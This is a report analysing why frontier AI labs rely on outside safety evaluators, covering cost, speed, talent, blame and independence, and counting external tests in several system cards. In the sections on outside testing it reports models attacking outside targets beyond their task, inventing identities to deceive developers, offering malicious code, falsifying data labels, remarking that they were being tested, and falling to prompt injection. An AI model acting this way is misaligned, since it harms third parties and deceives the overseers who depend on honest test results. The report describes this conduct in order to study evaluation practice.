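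A lab that hires more staff will not necessarily outsource less. If growth makes the lab slower, it may need quick outsiders more. An outside group that grows to several hundred people will probably also lose some of its speed. If labs outsource for speed, safety work would stay with small groups, though perhaps not the same ones.

Slow access can cancel a small group's speed advantage. Suppose the group can build and run a new test in three weeks, while a lab's own team takes eight. If the group first spends six weeks negotiating access, it finishes a week after the lab. A standing agreement that cuts the negotiation to one week would let it finish four weeks before the lab. According to *Expanding External Access*, common standards should reduce the time spent on terms.

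Outside investigators can be allowed into a lab and still lack the access they need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI employees with the right permissions might have answered some questions faster, even if the company was slow in other ways. A lab that wants quick outside work therefore has to give up some control over its systems, which is harder when those systems are more valuable.

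### Whether the experts can be hired

If labs use outside groups only because the experts work there, a rich enough lab can hire them or buy their group. Outsourcing then lasts only if the experts prefer to stay outside or would be less useful to the lab as employees.

Coase noticed that some people accept less money to be independent. He mentioned skilled steelworkers who left to run shops or work in insurance, and small shopkeepers who reportedly earned less than their own assistants. He listed the appeal of small firms as one possible limit on the size of large ones. Evaluators who turn down jobs at labs may also be giving up money for independence.

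A lab can overcome such preferences by paying enough, though. Suppose an evaluator's work is worth $1M a year to a lab while she stays at a nonprofit, where donors pay her salary. Because she values her freedom, she would join the lab for no less than $0.9M a year. Hiring her makes sense if her work as an employee would be worth more than $1.9M a year. A small lab might not have enough for her to do, but a much larger one could keep her busy all year, whereas at the nonprofit she divides her time between several labs. Her preference therefore only delays the move until the lab has grown enough.

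The lab's money matters less if the evaluator's work would be worth less once she joined. If her work as an employee were worth only $0.8M, no lab would gain by hiring her, however rich it was. She might lose credibility because the public would no longer see her as independent. She might also lose contact with other labs, which would have even more reason to fear leaks if a competitor employed her.

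Buying a whole group creates the same problem. If a lab bought the specialist in the earlier example and the other four labs left, the buyer would pay for the entire test suite. With four tests a year, its costs would triple from $1.6M to $4.8M, before access costs. With 40 tests, it would pay $12M as the owner, compared with $12.8M for buying the service and providing access. The purchase makes sense only for the larger lab, and only if the staff stay. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire shows that takeovers are a real possibility.

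Training more experts would reduce the shortage, but slowly. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the best evaluators need years of professional practice in a difficult field, which money alone cannot shorten. This is plausible for a virologist who writes biology questions, but less so for evaluators who mainly build software, because AI tools may let fewer people do more of that work. In both cases, scarcity alone would lead us to expect a bidding war, and the labs have more money to bid with than the nonprofits.

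*The California Report* gives a more durable reason for needing outsiders, which is that third-party evaluators are far more diverse than any developer's staff. A lab that doubles its workforce will still lack many of the languages, professions and experiences that could reveal a flaw. But this argument supports opening the model to many outsiders. It does little to explain why labs rely on a few specialist nonprofits, most of whose staff might have backgrounds similar to those of lab employees.

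### Someone else's money and someone else's fault

Donor funding can give even a rich lab a reason to use an outside specialist. If donors paid all the specialist's expenses in the earlier example, a lab running 40 tests would spend $4M on access, compared with $12M to do the work itself.

Donors might not be able to keep up as testing grows. The specialist's work would cost them $8M a year when the five labs ran 20 tests between them, and $44M when they ran 200. If donations stayed at $8M, the specialist could still afford only 20 tests, a tenth of what the labs wanted, and the labs would do the rest themselves or pay someone else to do it. Free outside work can therefore continue for years while its share of all safety testing shrinks.

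An outside review protects a lab from blame only if it persuades courts, regulators and customers to hold the lab less responsible for an accident. Suppose a lab faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1B, an expected loss of $10M. If a review would lead them to excuse a fifth of the loss, that protection is worth $2M a year. As a lab grows, so does the damage it could cause, which gives it a stronger incentive to share blame wherever blame-sharing works.

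A small nonprofit is poorly suited to helping a lab shift blame. It cannot pay for a major accident, so people seeking compensation will pursue the lab. A lab that wanted someone else to bear the loss would prefer a large, well-insured firm. A nonprofit can offer a respected name and evidence that the lab took reasonable care, but both depend on the public trusting the nonprofit. Blame-shifting exploits that trust, so it would probably stop working once people understood what the lab was doing.

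Outside reviews can also increase a lab's legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering wrongdoing, and that the law may require disclosure of what they find. Blame-shifting alone therefore doesn't easily explain why a lab would give evaluators wide access and editorial control.

A legal duty can keep outsiders involved even when hiring them no longer saves a developer money or protects its reputation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Illinois's SB 315, whose text requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

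### Contracts that cannot specify quality

Governments face a similar choice, but the work they judge mainly benefits the public. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares government employees with private contractors when a contract cannot fully describe good work. In its model, the provider can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, and cost cuts also reduce quality. A contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the savings. To be paid more for better work, it has to bargain with the government, and the two sides split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for either change and is easier to replace, so they have less reason to attempt either.

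For example, suppose a contractor tests models for a safety institute and could save $0.5M by having fewer experts check the results. Planning the cut takes effort worth $0.3M, and the weaker checks cost the public $0.4M. The contractor gains $0.2M, so it goes ahead, and society as a whole loses $0.2M. A government employee would receive almost none of the savings, so they would not plan the cut.

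Now suppose that either the contractor or the institute's employee could invent a better test worth $1M to the public, again with $0.3M of effort. The contractor would receive half the value, $0.5M, and so would invent the test. The institute could get 60% of the value of an employee's idea without the employee, leaving $0.4M to bargain over. The employee would receive half of that, $0.2M, which is too little to justify the effort. With the contractor, society gains $0.7M from the invention and loses $0.2M from the cost cut, so contracting is better. If there were nothing useful left to invent, in-house work would be better.

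Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to several public services. Contractors are a good choice for weapons because innovation matters and the government can specify how a weapon should perform. Prisons are more difficult, especially where guards may have to use force, because a contract cannot describe every situation that justifies force. Only four of the 88 private prisons in a 1995 American census were maximum security. Foreign policy should stay with government employees because nobody can predict what the government will want, and a contractor could charge heavily for every change.

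AI safety testing has something in common with all three. Innovation is valuable because old tests become less useful. But a clean result can mean the model is safe or the test was weak, and the government may not be able to use the contract to tell which. An institute could reduce this problem by giving contractors some models with known hidden dangers and paying them according to how many of those dangers they find. That would be closer to buying a weapon with a specified performance. Deciding which dangers matter, and what to do about a bad result, is more like foreign policy. Even a government that contracts out most of its testing therefore has good reasons to keep those decisions in-house.

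The model fits a profit-making contractor better than a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners who can keep the savings from weaker tests, though it might spend them on research it finds more interesting. Its staff also likely care about the results, since otherwise they would probably have taken better-paid jobs. For both reasons, a group such as SecureBio is probably less likely than a private prison company to cut costs in harmful ways, though it still might.

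Secrecy can also favour in-house work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a proposal by Merlin Stein and others that public auditors with security clearances should evaluate the most critical risks. As a safety institute gains cleared staff, it could take over these evaluations and leave the rest to private groups. Brundage and colleagues note that governments already tend to specialise in risks that match their national priorities and security expertise.

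### Too little money, or rules that money cannot change

"Lack of technical capacity" can mean that an agency cannot afford experts or that it has the money but is not allowed to pay them enough, and these problems need different solutions.

An agency that hires contractors only because it is short of money will probably bring the work in-house as its budget grows. But contractors cost money too, so a tight budget explains hiring them only if they are cheaper, perhaps because they use the same test suite for several clients, or if someone else is paying.

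Pay rules can lead a government institute to outsource more as its budget grows. Suppose an institute may pay a specialist no more than $200,000 a year, but the people it needs want $400,000. Doubling its budget does not help it hire them, but it can use the money to pay a contractor who employs them, since the salary limit does not apply to the contractor's staff. The same can happen if recruitment or security clearance takes so long that good applicants accept other jobs. To bring the work in-house, the government would have to change its rules, and a bigger budget might make that seem less urgent.

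*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* gives another reason why money may not be enough. The paper replies to Hart and colleagues, who assume that government managers are easier to replace than private ones. It attributes government managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to softer budgets, which a government is willing to relax after overspending. If so, an institute could become much richer without giving its managers more reason to develop better tests.

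An agency without experts will also struggle to supervise a contractor. Hart and colleagues describe a private immigration detention centre whose operator, ESMOR, told guards not to share information with the government officials working there. A later government report found that the agency had not done all it could to enforce the contract. A safety institute that outsources all its technical work could have similar trouble, because it couldn't tell a thorough test from a careless one. It needs some experts of its own even if it plans to leave most tests to contractors.

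The table separates the versions of each explanation that lead to different predictions. "Growth" means the lab or institute gains staff, money and work, with other conditions unchanged.

| Explanation | Effect of growth on outsourcing | What would make it last | Does it favour small groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better specialists: shared costs | Falls if each test adds access costs | More labs, costlier test suites or cheaper access | No |
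| Better specialists: speed | Rises if growth makes the lab slower | Access terms agreed in advance | Yes, while they stay small |
| Scarce people | Falls as labs hire experts or buy groups | Experts who will not join, or who would lose value by joining | Only if experts prefer them |
| Cost shifting | The outside share falls if donations do not keep up | Donors who pay for growing demand | Yes, if donors prefer them |
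| Blame shifting | Rises as possible losses grow | Courts, regulators and the public excusing labs that use outsiders | Only if their names carry trust |
| Government capacity: too little money | Falls | Budgets that grow more slowly than the work | No |
| Government capacity: pay and hiring rules | May rise as the agency can afford more contracts | Rules that stay the same | Only if the experts work there |

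## Counts: how much testing outsiders do, and how many people can do it

Whether labs will take safety testing back in-house depends partly on how much of it they outsource now. They outsourced very little in 2024. That May, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored labs' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, published a post titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but as far as he could tell, labs had given it no special access since.

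In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with results from at least three outside groups, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with results from METR. Outside testing is now normal at both labs, but it is still a small part of the testing they report.

### Counting the tests of GPT-6 Astra

With each major model, labs publish a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) arranges results under numbered headings, so this report counts each lowest-level heading with results as one test. A test is external if an outside group ran it and in-house if OpenAI ran it, even if someone else wrote the questions. If OpenAI and an outside group both have results under one heading, each set of results counts as a separate test.

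The count below covers how Astra responds to risky requests, resists attacks and handles health questions, and whether it gets facts wrong. It also covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. It leaves out monitoring and dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, so it does not measure the share of all Astra testing that outsiders do.

| Area | In-house | External | Outside group |
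|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to risky requests | 4 | 0 | |
| Resistance to attacks | 3 | 1 | Gray Swan |
| Health | 2 | 0 | |
| Factual errors | 1 | 0 | |
| Alignment | 11 | 2 | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Total | 21 | 3 | |

Outsiders ran one test in eight. Excluding UK AISI, which is a government body, private outside groups ran only one in twelve. Counting differently would change these figures somewhat. Under three of the in-house headings, OpenAI mainly re-examined the model's written reasoning from other tests or from training, and leaving these out would raise the outside share to one in seven. UK AISI ran two evaluations under one heading and Apollo used six test environments, but in-house headings can cover a lot of work too. For one of them, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models.

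OpenAI kept all its tests on self-harm, users under 18 and health in-house. This suggests that labs don't use outsiders only for credibility, because parents and patients have as much reason as anyone to doubt a lab's word. The specialist explanation fits better, since Apollo specialises in deception and Gray Swan is a security company that builds automated attacks on AI systems. But OpenAI may also want a second opinion mainly where a failure could be catastrophic, which would fit the independence explanation.

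OpenAI also uses outsiders for testing related to hacking. Its card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, lists external red-teaming campaigns, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and UK AISI's tests of the cyber safeguards.

### Which outside results could change a decision

Counting tests gives a trivial test the same weight as a decisive one. An outside test could change a decision if a bad result would give the lab a reason to delay the release, restrict the model or add a safeguard. All three outside tests of Astra meet this standard, though OpenAI could have learned more from some than from others.

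Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, about a third of the 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own attacks, the share that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell 18-fold.

Part of the difference comes from how each test measures success. If OpenAI's attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have fallen from about 44% to 3%, or 14-fold. That is still a much bigger improvement than Gray Swan found. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used for its own test, so the in-house figure may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with that attacker. An outside test is useful for this reason, even if nobody doubts OpenAI's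 honesty.

UK AISI's result gave OpenAI the most reason to act. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside targets. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers and offered malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did this in two of 500 runs, which suggests clearer instructions would prevent most of these attacks.

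OpenAI's most similar in-house test gave models very difficult hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, but Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's test supported that warning.

It is somewhat unclear what UK AISI's result means for real use. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the model might behave better if it treated the targets as real. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking outside targets. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its findings.

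Apollo had three days for its tests and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate of 0.17%, a test with only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification, so access generous enough for 10,000 runs made Apollo much less likely to miss the problem.

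In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. A bad result might still have delayed the release.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying its alignment evaluations showed overall that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. A card published with a model cannot show what the lab would have done without a particular result. UK AISI's findings might have led OpenAI to monitor Astra more closely, or OpenAI might have already planned to.

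UK AISI's test does show why an outside team can be useful to a lab that already tests thoroughly. Suppose an in-house test misses 10% of dangers and an outside test misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 3% of dangers get past both. A second in-house test might miss fewer dangers on its own than the outside test, but if its designers share the first team's assumptions, it could miss half of what the first test missed, and 5% would get past both. So a lab might sensibly use a less skilled outsider who makes different mistakes.

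### Claude Opus 5.5 and the models that follow it

Anthropic's online summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card covers eight assessments. Anthropic (2026) attributes one to METR and another to "expert red teaming", without naming the experts' employer. The other six appear to be in-house. Anthropic chose which results to include, so the proportions are not comparable with those for Astra.

| Risk area | In-house | External | Could the external result change a decision? |
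|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | 1 | 0 | |
| Escaping containment or hiding tasks | 2 | 0 | |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 1 (METR) | Yes, if METR had found the model close to the threshold |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 0 | |
| New chemical and biological weapons | 1 | Expert red teaming, affiliation unclear | Yes, and Anthropic relied on it |

METR tested whether Opus 5.5 could do the work of Anthropic's researchers. On Anthropic's internal test, built from engineering problems its staff had solved, the model scored 55.8%. Anthropic would expect a model that could replace those staff to score 85%. It says only that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. Because the gap was 29 percentage points, METR would have had to disagree strongly to change the conclusion. METR's test would matter much more for a model that scored 80%.

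The experts who tested for new weapons had more influence. They found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that people outside the field did not notice. Anthropic gives these weaknesses as its reason for concluding that Opus 5.5 could not replace scarce human experts and was therefore below its threshold. If the experts were outside contractors, this would be good evidence that labs need specialist skill, but not that they want independence, since Anthropic reported the findings itself.

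One outside test can support several releases. Anthropic concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were below its threshold for automated research because Opus 5.5 was below it too. METR's test of Opus 5.5 therefore indirectly supported all three releases. Anthropic also used only automated tests to check Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biology, because the model was not among its most capable. Counting across all of a lab's models would make outside testing look rarer, even if outsiders had checked every model that came close to a threshold.

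The names also change from model to model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists external testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. One or two cards are therefore a poor guide to which groups a lab uses and cannot show whether the outside share is rising or falling. Extending the count to the whole industry would also be difficult, since companies differ in how they document their models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the adoption of such documents as uneven.

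Outsiders contribute to many in-house tests too. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed with other universities and several labs, to build its test with the forbidden target. Anthropic measures prompt injection with a benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI and CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

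Gray Swan resembles the shared specialist in Stigler's theory, because it can spread the cost of developing attacks over several labs. Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's benchmark to compare its models with those of other developers. The counting rule treats a test as in-house if the lab runs it, so it understates how much labs depend on outsiders for their methods. But a lab that runs an outsider's test on its own model still controls what happens to the result, so borrowing the test doesn't add credibility.

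### Outsiders without inside access

Many people outside the labs test AI models without a special arrangement. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. These assessments can start only once the product is available, too late to affect the decision to release it. They also tend to lack important details, such as the exact conditions of a lab's tests and whether the lab softened or withheld bad results.

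Access does not remove all of these problems. Developers usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also have considerable influence over when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how much confidence an audit deserves. The best current AI audits reach only the lowest level, at which auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.

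The tests of Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore among the small share of outside assessments done by unusually well-informed testers. Someone who counted every published assessment of an AI model would greatly overestimate how much checking outsiders do before release.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines the related problem of people taking part in evaluations they don't control. It separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing, data, money and access to models). The researchers searched more than 200 sources and selected 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They also examined what each of the ten members of the international network of safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests.

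African teams often supplied data, knowledge of languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure and the overall framework. Teams that controlled design but not infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. The joint tests had a similar division of labour, although most of the institutes came from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the published records do not show it running a model.

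The study relies on public documents, so it could have missed work that nobody recorded. Its sample includes only projects visible enough to find, and institutions in Europe, the United States or Singapore led four of the twelve. Still, its distinction is useful for judging the evaluators of frontier models. Apollo designed its tests of Astra, but OpenAI decided how long Apollo could run them and which models' reasoning Apollo could read. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with those of GPT-5.5.

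The paper's classification would also treat METR's two main kinds of support differently. A donor's grant counts as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, but credits from a company count as only partly under the evaluator's control because the company could withdraw them. A large grant to METR can pay for more researchers and computers but cannot replace access to an unreleased model.

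### How small the outside sector is

METR has about 35 employees. It received $13.6M in contributions in 2024 and had about $71M in funding commitments in 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models on legal, financial and other professional tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30.

No census of the sector exists, but Freedman estimates that it has a few dozen organisations. If there were 36, each as big as METR, they would employ 1,260 people, less than a quarter of Anthropic's staff. The number of people who test models is probably lower, because METR is one of the bigger groups and not everyone at these organisations does testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, more than METR has employees, but writing about audits takes different skills from carrying them out.

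The size of the sector limits how much work labs could send out. Anthropic released five models in September and early October 2026: Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Suppose that a thorough review of one model takes five evaluators six weeks, or 30 person-weeks. If an outside group has 35 employees and 25 of them do this work for 45 weeks a year, it can complete about 37 reviews a year. The group may still fall short, because several labs release models, often at about the same time, and it also has to develop new tests. Ten reviews in the same six weeks would take 50 evaluators, twice as many as it has.

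Some groups may be small just because the sector is young. Vals AI's headcount has nearly quadrupled, and METR now has the money to expand. If demand keeps growing, labs may continue to use outside groups that are no longer small.

### Savings too small to explain the reliance

The money that METR's free assessments save labs is tiny compared with the labs' revenue. EconoTimes put Anthropic's revenue per employee at more than $6.6M, which implies about $35B for the whole company. METR's total contributions in 2024 were roughly equal to the revenue from two Anthropic employees, and its $71M of commitments in 2026 to the revenue from eleven, or 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue.

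If Anthropic had to pay the entire $71M itself, the expense would still be small next to the cost of a delayed release or a serious accident. A lab that spends heavily on computing might be short of cash despite large revenue, and a manager with a tight budget might welcome free help, but a saving of this size doesn't explain the whole company's policy.

Anthropic's growth is better evidence that cost isn't the main reason for using outsiders. Its quarterly revenue is up 86-fold since the end of 2024, so any fixed saving is now 86 times smaller relative to revenue. Yet instead of depending on outsiders less, Anthropic gave METR closer access, which also takes up more of its own employees' time.

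This argument applies only to cost. A lab rich enough to ignore an evaluator's fees could still value having someone to share the blame. We also can't tell from the numbers whether a lab wants to shift blame or really wants independent criticism, since it would send the same test to the same group in either case.

### Whether the experts are outside

Beth Barnes's statement that METR struggles to hire fits its finances. If each researcher cost METR $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $71M would support 35 people for about four years. Some of the commitments may cover several years, but METR seems to have enough money to expand faster than it has.

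This shows that good evaluators are scarce, but the talent explanation also requires them to be outside the labs. Many of those now outside started inside, as Barnes did. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two former OpenAI employees among its authors, Miles Brundage, who led the paper, and Steven Adler. The labs found these experts but had difficulty keeping them.

People also move from outside groups to labs. Fabien Roger, who studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, left Redwood Research for Anthropic. A few cases aren't enough to tell which move is more common. But if labs keep hiring from outside groups, the people who stay will increasingly be those who don't want to work at a lab. People would then accept later offers less often than the first ones, and a lab's hiring could slow even as it became richer.

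Labs could probably afford to pay these experts more. If the 35 people in the example each earned the full $500,000, hiring all of them at double that would cost a lab $35M a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. So if they stay outside, either they value their independence more than the money or they would be less useful to the lab as employees.

If more people moved between labs and evaluators, it would also be harder for evaluators to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between labs and audit roles. The rule would help prevent conflicts of interest, but it would make experts even scarcer in the short term. If five of a group's 35 employees had recently worked at one lab, the group would lose a seventh of its staff for any review of that lab, probably including the people who knew its systems best.

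### Buying a whole group

OpenAI reportedly approached Goodfire about buying it for more than $5B, about 70 times METR's commitments for 2026. This is the clearest sign that a lab may want to own outside expertise. If the report is correct, OpenAI was willing to pay far more to bring this work in-house than it could save by leaving it outside.

The case fits the talent explanation well, because OpenAI tried to buy Goodfire and, when Goodfire declined, signed a contract for its help. But the price would have covered Goodfire's technology and future business as well as its researchers. Goodfire also helps developers understand their models, and a lab's engineers can use that help whether or not the public trusts Goodfire. METR's value depends more on public trust, so a lab that bought METR would destroy much of that value.

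Labs have completed smaller deals. The team behind Humanloop, which made software for evaluating AI applications, joined Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software looks for security flaws in AI applications. Both companies sold tools to businesses and were not known for publishing independent judgements of a frontier lab's models, so the deals suggest that labs will take over testing tools more readily than independent reviewers.

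METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could sell them to a lab. OpenAI reportedly tried to buy Goodfire, and a lab could buy companies such as Gray Swan and Vals AI if their shareholders agreed. A lab could still hire a nonprofit's staff one at a time, or a whole team could resign together.

Companies other than AI labs can also buy small outside groups. After Accenture acquired Faculty, Faculty's staff still worked outside the labs, but no longer for a small organisation.

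## Stated reasons: what labs and evaluators say

Labs have publicly explained why they use outsiders, and some evaluators have explained why they work outside the labs. The labs mostly cite trust and expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic and their industry body do not give blame as a reason in any of their main statements.

A stated reason is good evidence of a lab's motive only if a lab with a different motive would have been less likely to give it. Suppose that 95% of labs that want credible findings would cite public trust, and so would 90% of labs that want to shift blame. If we start by thinking the two motives are equally likely, we should be only 51.4% confident that a lab that cites trust wants credibility. A lab's silence about blame is even weaker evidence. If one blame-shifting lab in a hundred would admit its motive, silence lowers the chance that a lab is shifting blame from 50% to 49.7%.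 A statement deserves more weight if it embarrasses the speaker or if others could easily disprove it.

### What the labs say they need

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside tests protect the company against self-confirmation and blind spots, and that openness about them builds trust. Only building trust requires disclosing the results, since a lab worried about blind spots would benefit even from a test it kept secret. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, which makes their work less convincing to the public but no less useful to the company.

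Sometimes OpenAI uses outsiders even though it thinks its own staff are better placed to do the work. In 2025 it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI trained the model further to make it more dangerous. It then asked outside groups to spend several weeks reviewing these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations other than the major labs had the infrastructure and expertise to do so. Some of the reviewers' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

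That review can be explained by a wish for a second opinion, but not by a shortage of specialists inside OpenAI. If the most important experiments keep getting more expensive, outside groups may do less testing and more reviewing, but labs may need them just as much.

A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled a lab employee saying, much more bluntly, that outside evaluators were very slow and that labs were far better at getting models to show what they can do. This is a paraphrase of a conversation with an unnamed person, so it is weak evidence. But if many people in labs privately agree, labs that still use outsiders probably do so more for credibility than for skill.

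OpenAI needs outside knowledge in some fields. For ChatGPT Agent, and later for GPT-5, it had a panel of biology experts test their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. A lab may need each expert only briefly, so it has little reason to employ them all. But it can recruit them individually, without an organisation like METR.

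The labs' main joint statement is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies. It describes outsiders confirming a lab's own results, testing the same claims with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the lab lacks. With outside specialists, a lab doesn't have to keep large permanent teams for every possible risk. This advantage shrinks as the lab releases more models. A biology team needed for six weeks per major model is busy for 12 weeks a year if the lab releases two models, but for 48 weeks if it releases eight.

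The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders can be particularly helpful in classified fields, where a lab may lack the data as well as the expertise. Hiring more people would not get a lab the data, because even a company with 50,000 employees needs a government's permission to read secret information about nuclear weapons. Labs will therefore need outsiders in these fields as long as the information stays secret, but those outsiders are more likely to be government agencies or cleared contractors than small nonprofits.

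The Forum's members ask for less independence than the credibility explanation would require. They accept that a lab's own employees could carry out an open-ended assessment, in which testers choose their methods, if they were sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. A separate internal team might well find blind spots, and a growing lab could more easily afford one, but it would do little to convince anyone who distrusts the company. To the extent that labs care more about independent methods than about public trust, they may outsource less as they grow.

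The Forum also warns that there are few qualified outside organisations and few people who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a dangerous field. METR's difficulty in hiring suggests this is true. The claim also gives labs a convenient excuse for using few outsiders.

### Anthropic's requirements and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's October 2026 explanation relies more on independence. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know. It has four requirements for evaluators and defines two of them quite strictly. Expertise includes recognising how a test can go wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Independence means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

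Accenture falls short of that standard because Anthropic is paying it directly for the first phase of its work. Anthropic thinks that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead. In saying so, it comes close to admitting that the present arrangement is unsatisfactory, which is better evidence that it cares about independence than general praise of outside scrutiny would be. But a lab that just wanted someone else to cover the cost would recommend the same thing.

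Cost is unlikely to be the main motive, given the sums. According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1B in this area over five years. That averages at least $200M a year each, while METR raised commitments of about $71M in the six months to mid-August 2026. The plan also suggests that Anthropic has no particular preference for small evaluators.

Anthropic's definition of independence leaves out shared beliefs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who doubt METR's independence because the group comes from the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic also has ties. Refusing all money from the labs would not answer this objection. Anthropic might need evaluators with different backgrounds to convince such critics, even if METR's work were faultless.

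A rule that Anthropic adopted earlier in 2026 is more informative than its October explanation, because the rule specifies when the company must use an outsider. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy for managing severe risks. Under the policy, an independent third party must review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report. The requirement depends on how much is withheld from the public, which fits the credibility explanation, and hiring more safety staff would not remove it. However, Anthropic decides which redactions are significant, and the bar for "highly capable" is very high, so the rule may rarely apply.

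In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring developers to let a qualified third party test any model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks arrive sooner. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly, and this argument applies however many testers a lab employs.

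Amodei's proposal would give the government a power it could use against his own company, so it counts for more than a statement about trust. Still, the law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic might find it easier to comply because it already works with outside evaluators. The proposal's case for outsiders also has little to do with small groups, because Amodei would accept either authorised private organisations or a government agency as the third party, and an agency could end up doing all the testing.

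Amodei gave evaluators another purpose in his September 2026 essay. According to Clubic, he called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But Reuters says AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. A lab may invite evaluators because it hopes they will make stricter limits unnecessary, though it is unlikely to say so publicly. Such a lab might lose interest in evaluators once it no longer feared those limits.

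Cost is easier to judge, because outsiders could contradict the labs' claim about it. OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with money or free use of its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. METR's refusal of fees is consistent with this. If OpenAI is telling the truth, it would have paid for METR's assessments, and they are free because METR chose not to charge.

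The table sorts the labs' reasons under the five explanations and gives the likely effect of a lab's growth if each reason is sincere.

| Explanation | What labs say | Effect of growth on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outsiders build trust (OpenAI) and can check evidence that the public cannot see (Anthropic) | Little or none |
| Better specialists | Different methods reveal blind spots (OpenAI), and labs avoid large permanent teams (Frontier Model Forum) | Blind spots remain, but permanent teams become worthwhile |
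| Scarce people | Few people have both testing skill and knowledge of the field (Frontier Model Forum) | Weakens if the lab can hire them |
| Cost or blame | Payment is available to assessors who want it (OpenAI); nothing about blame | Unknown |
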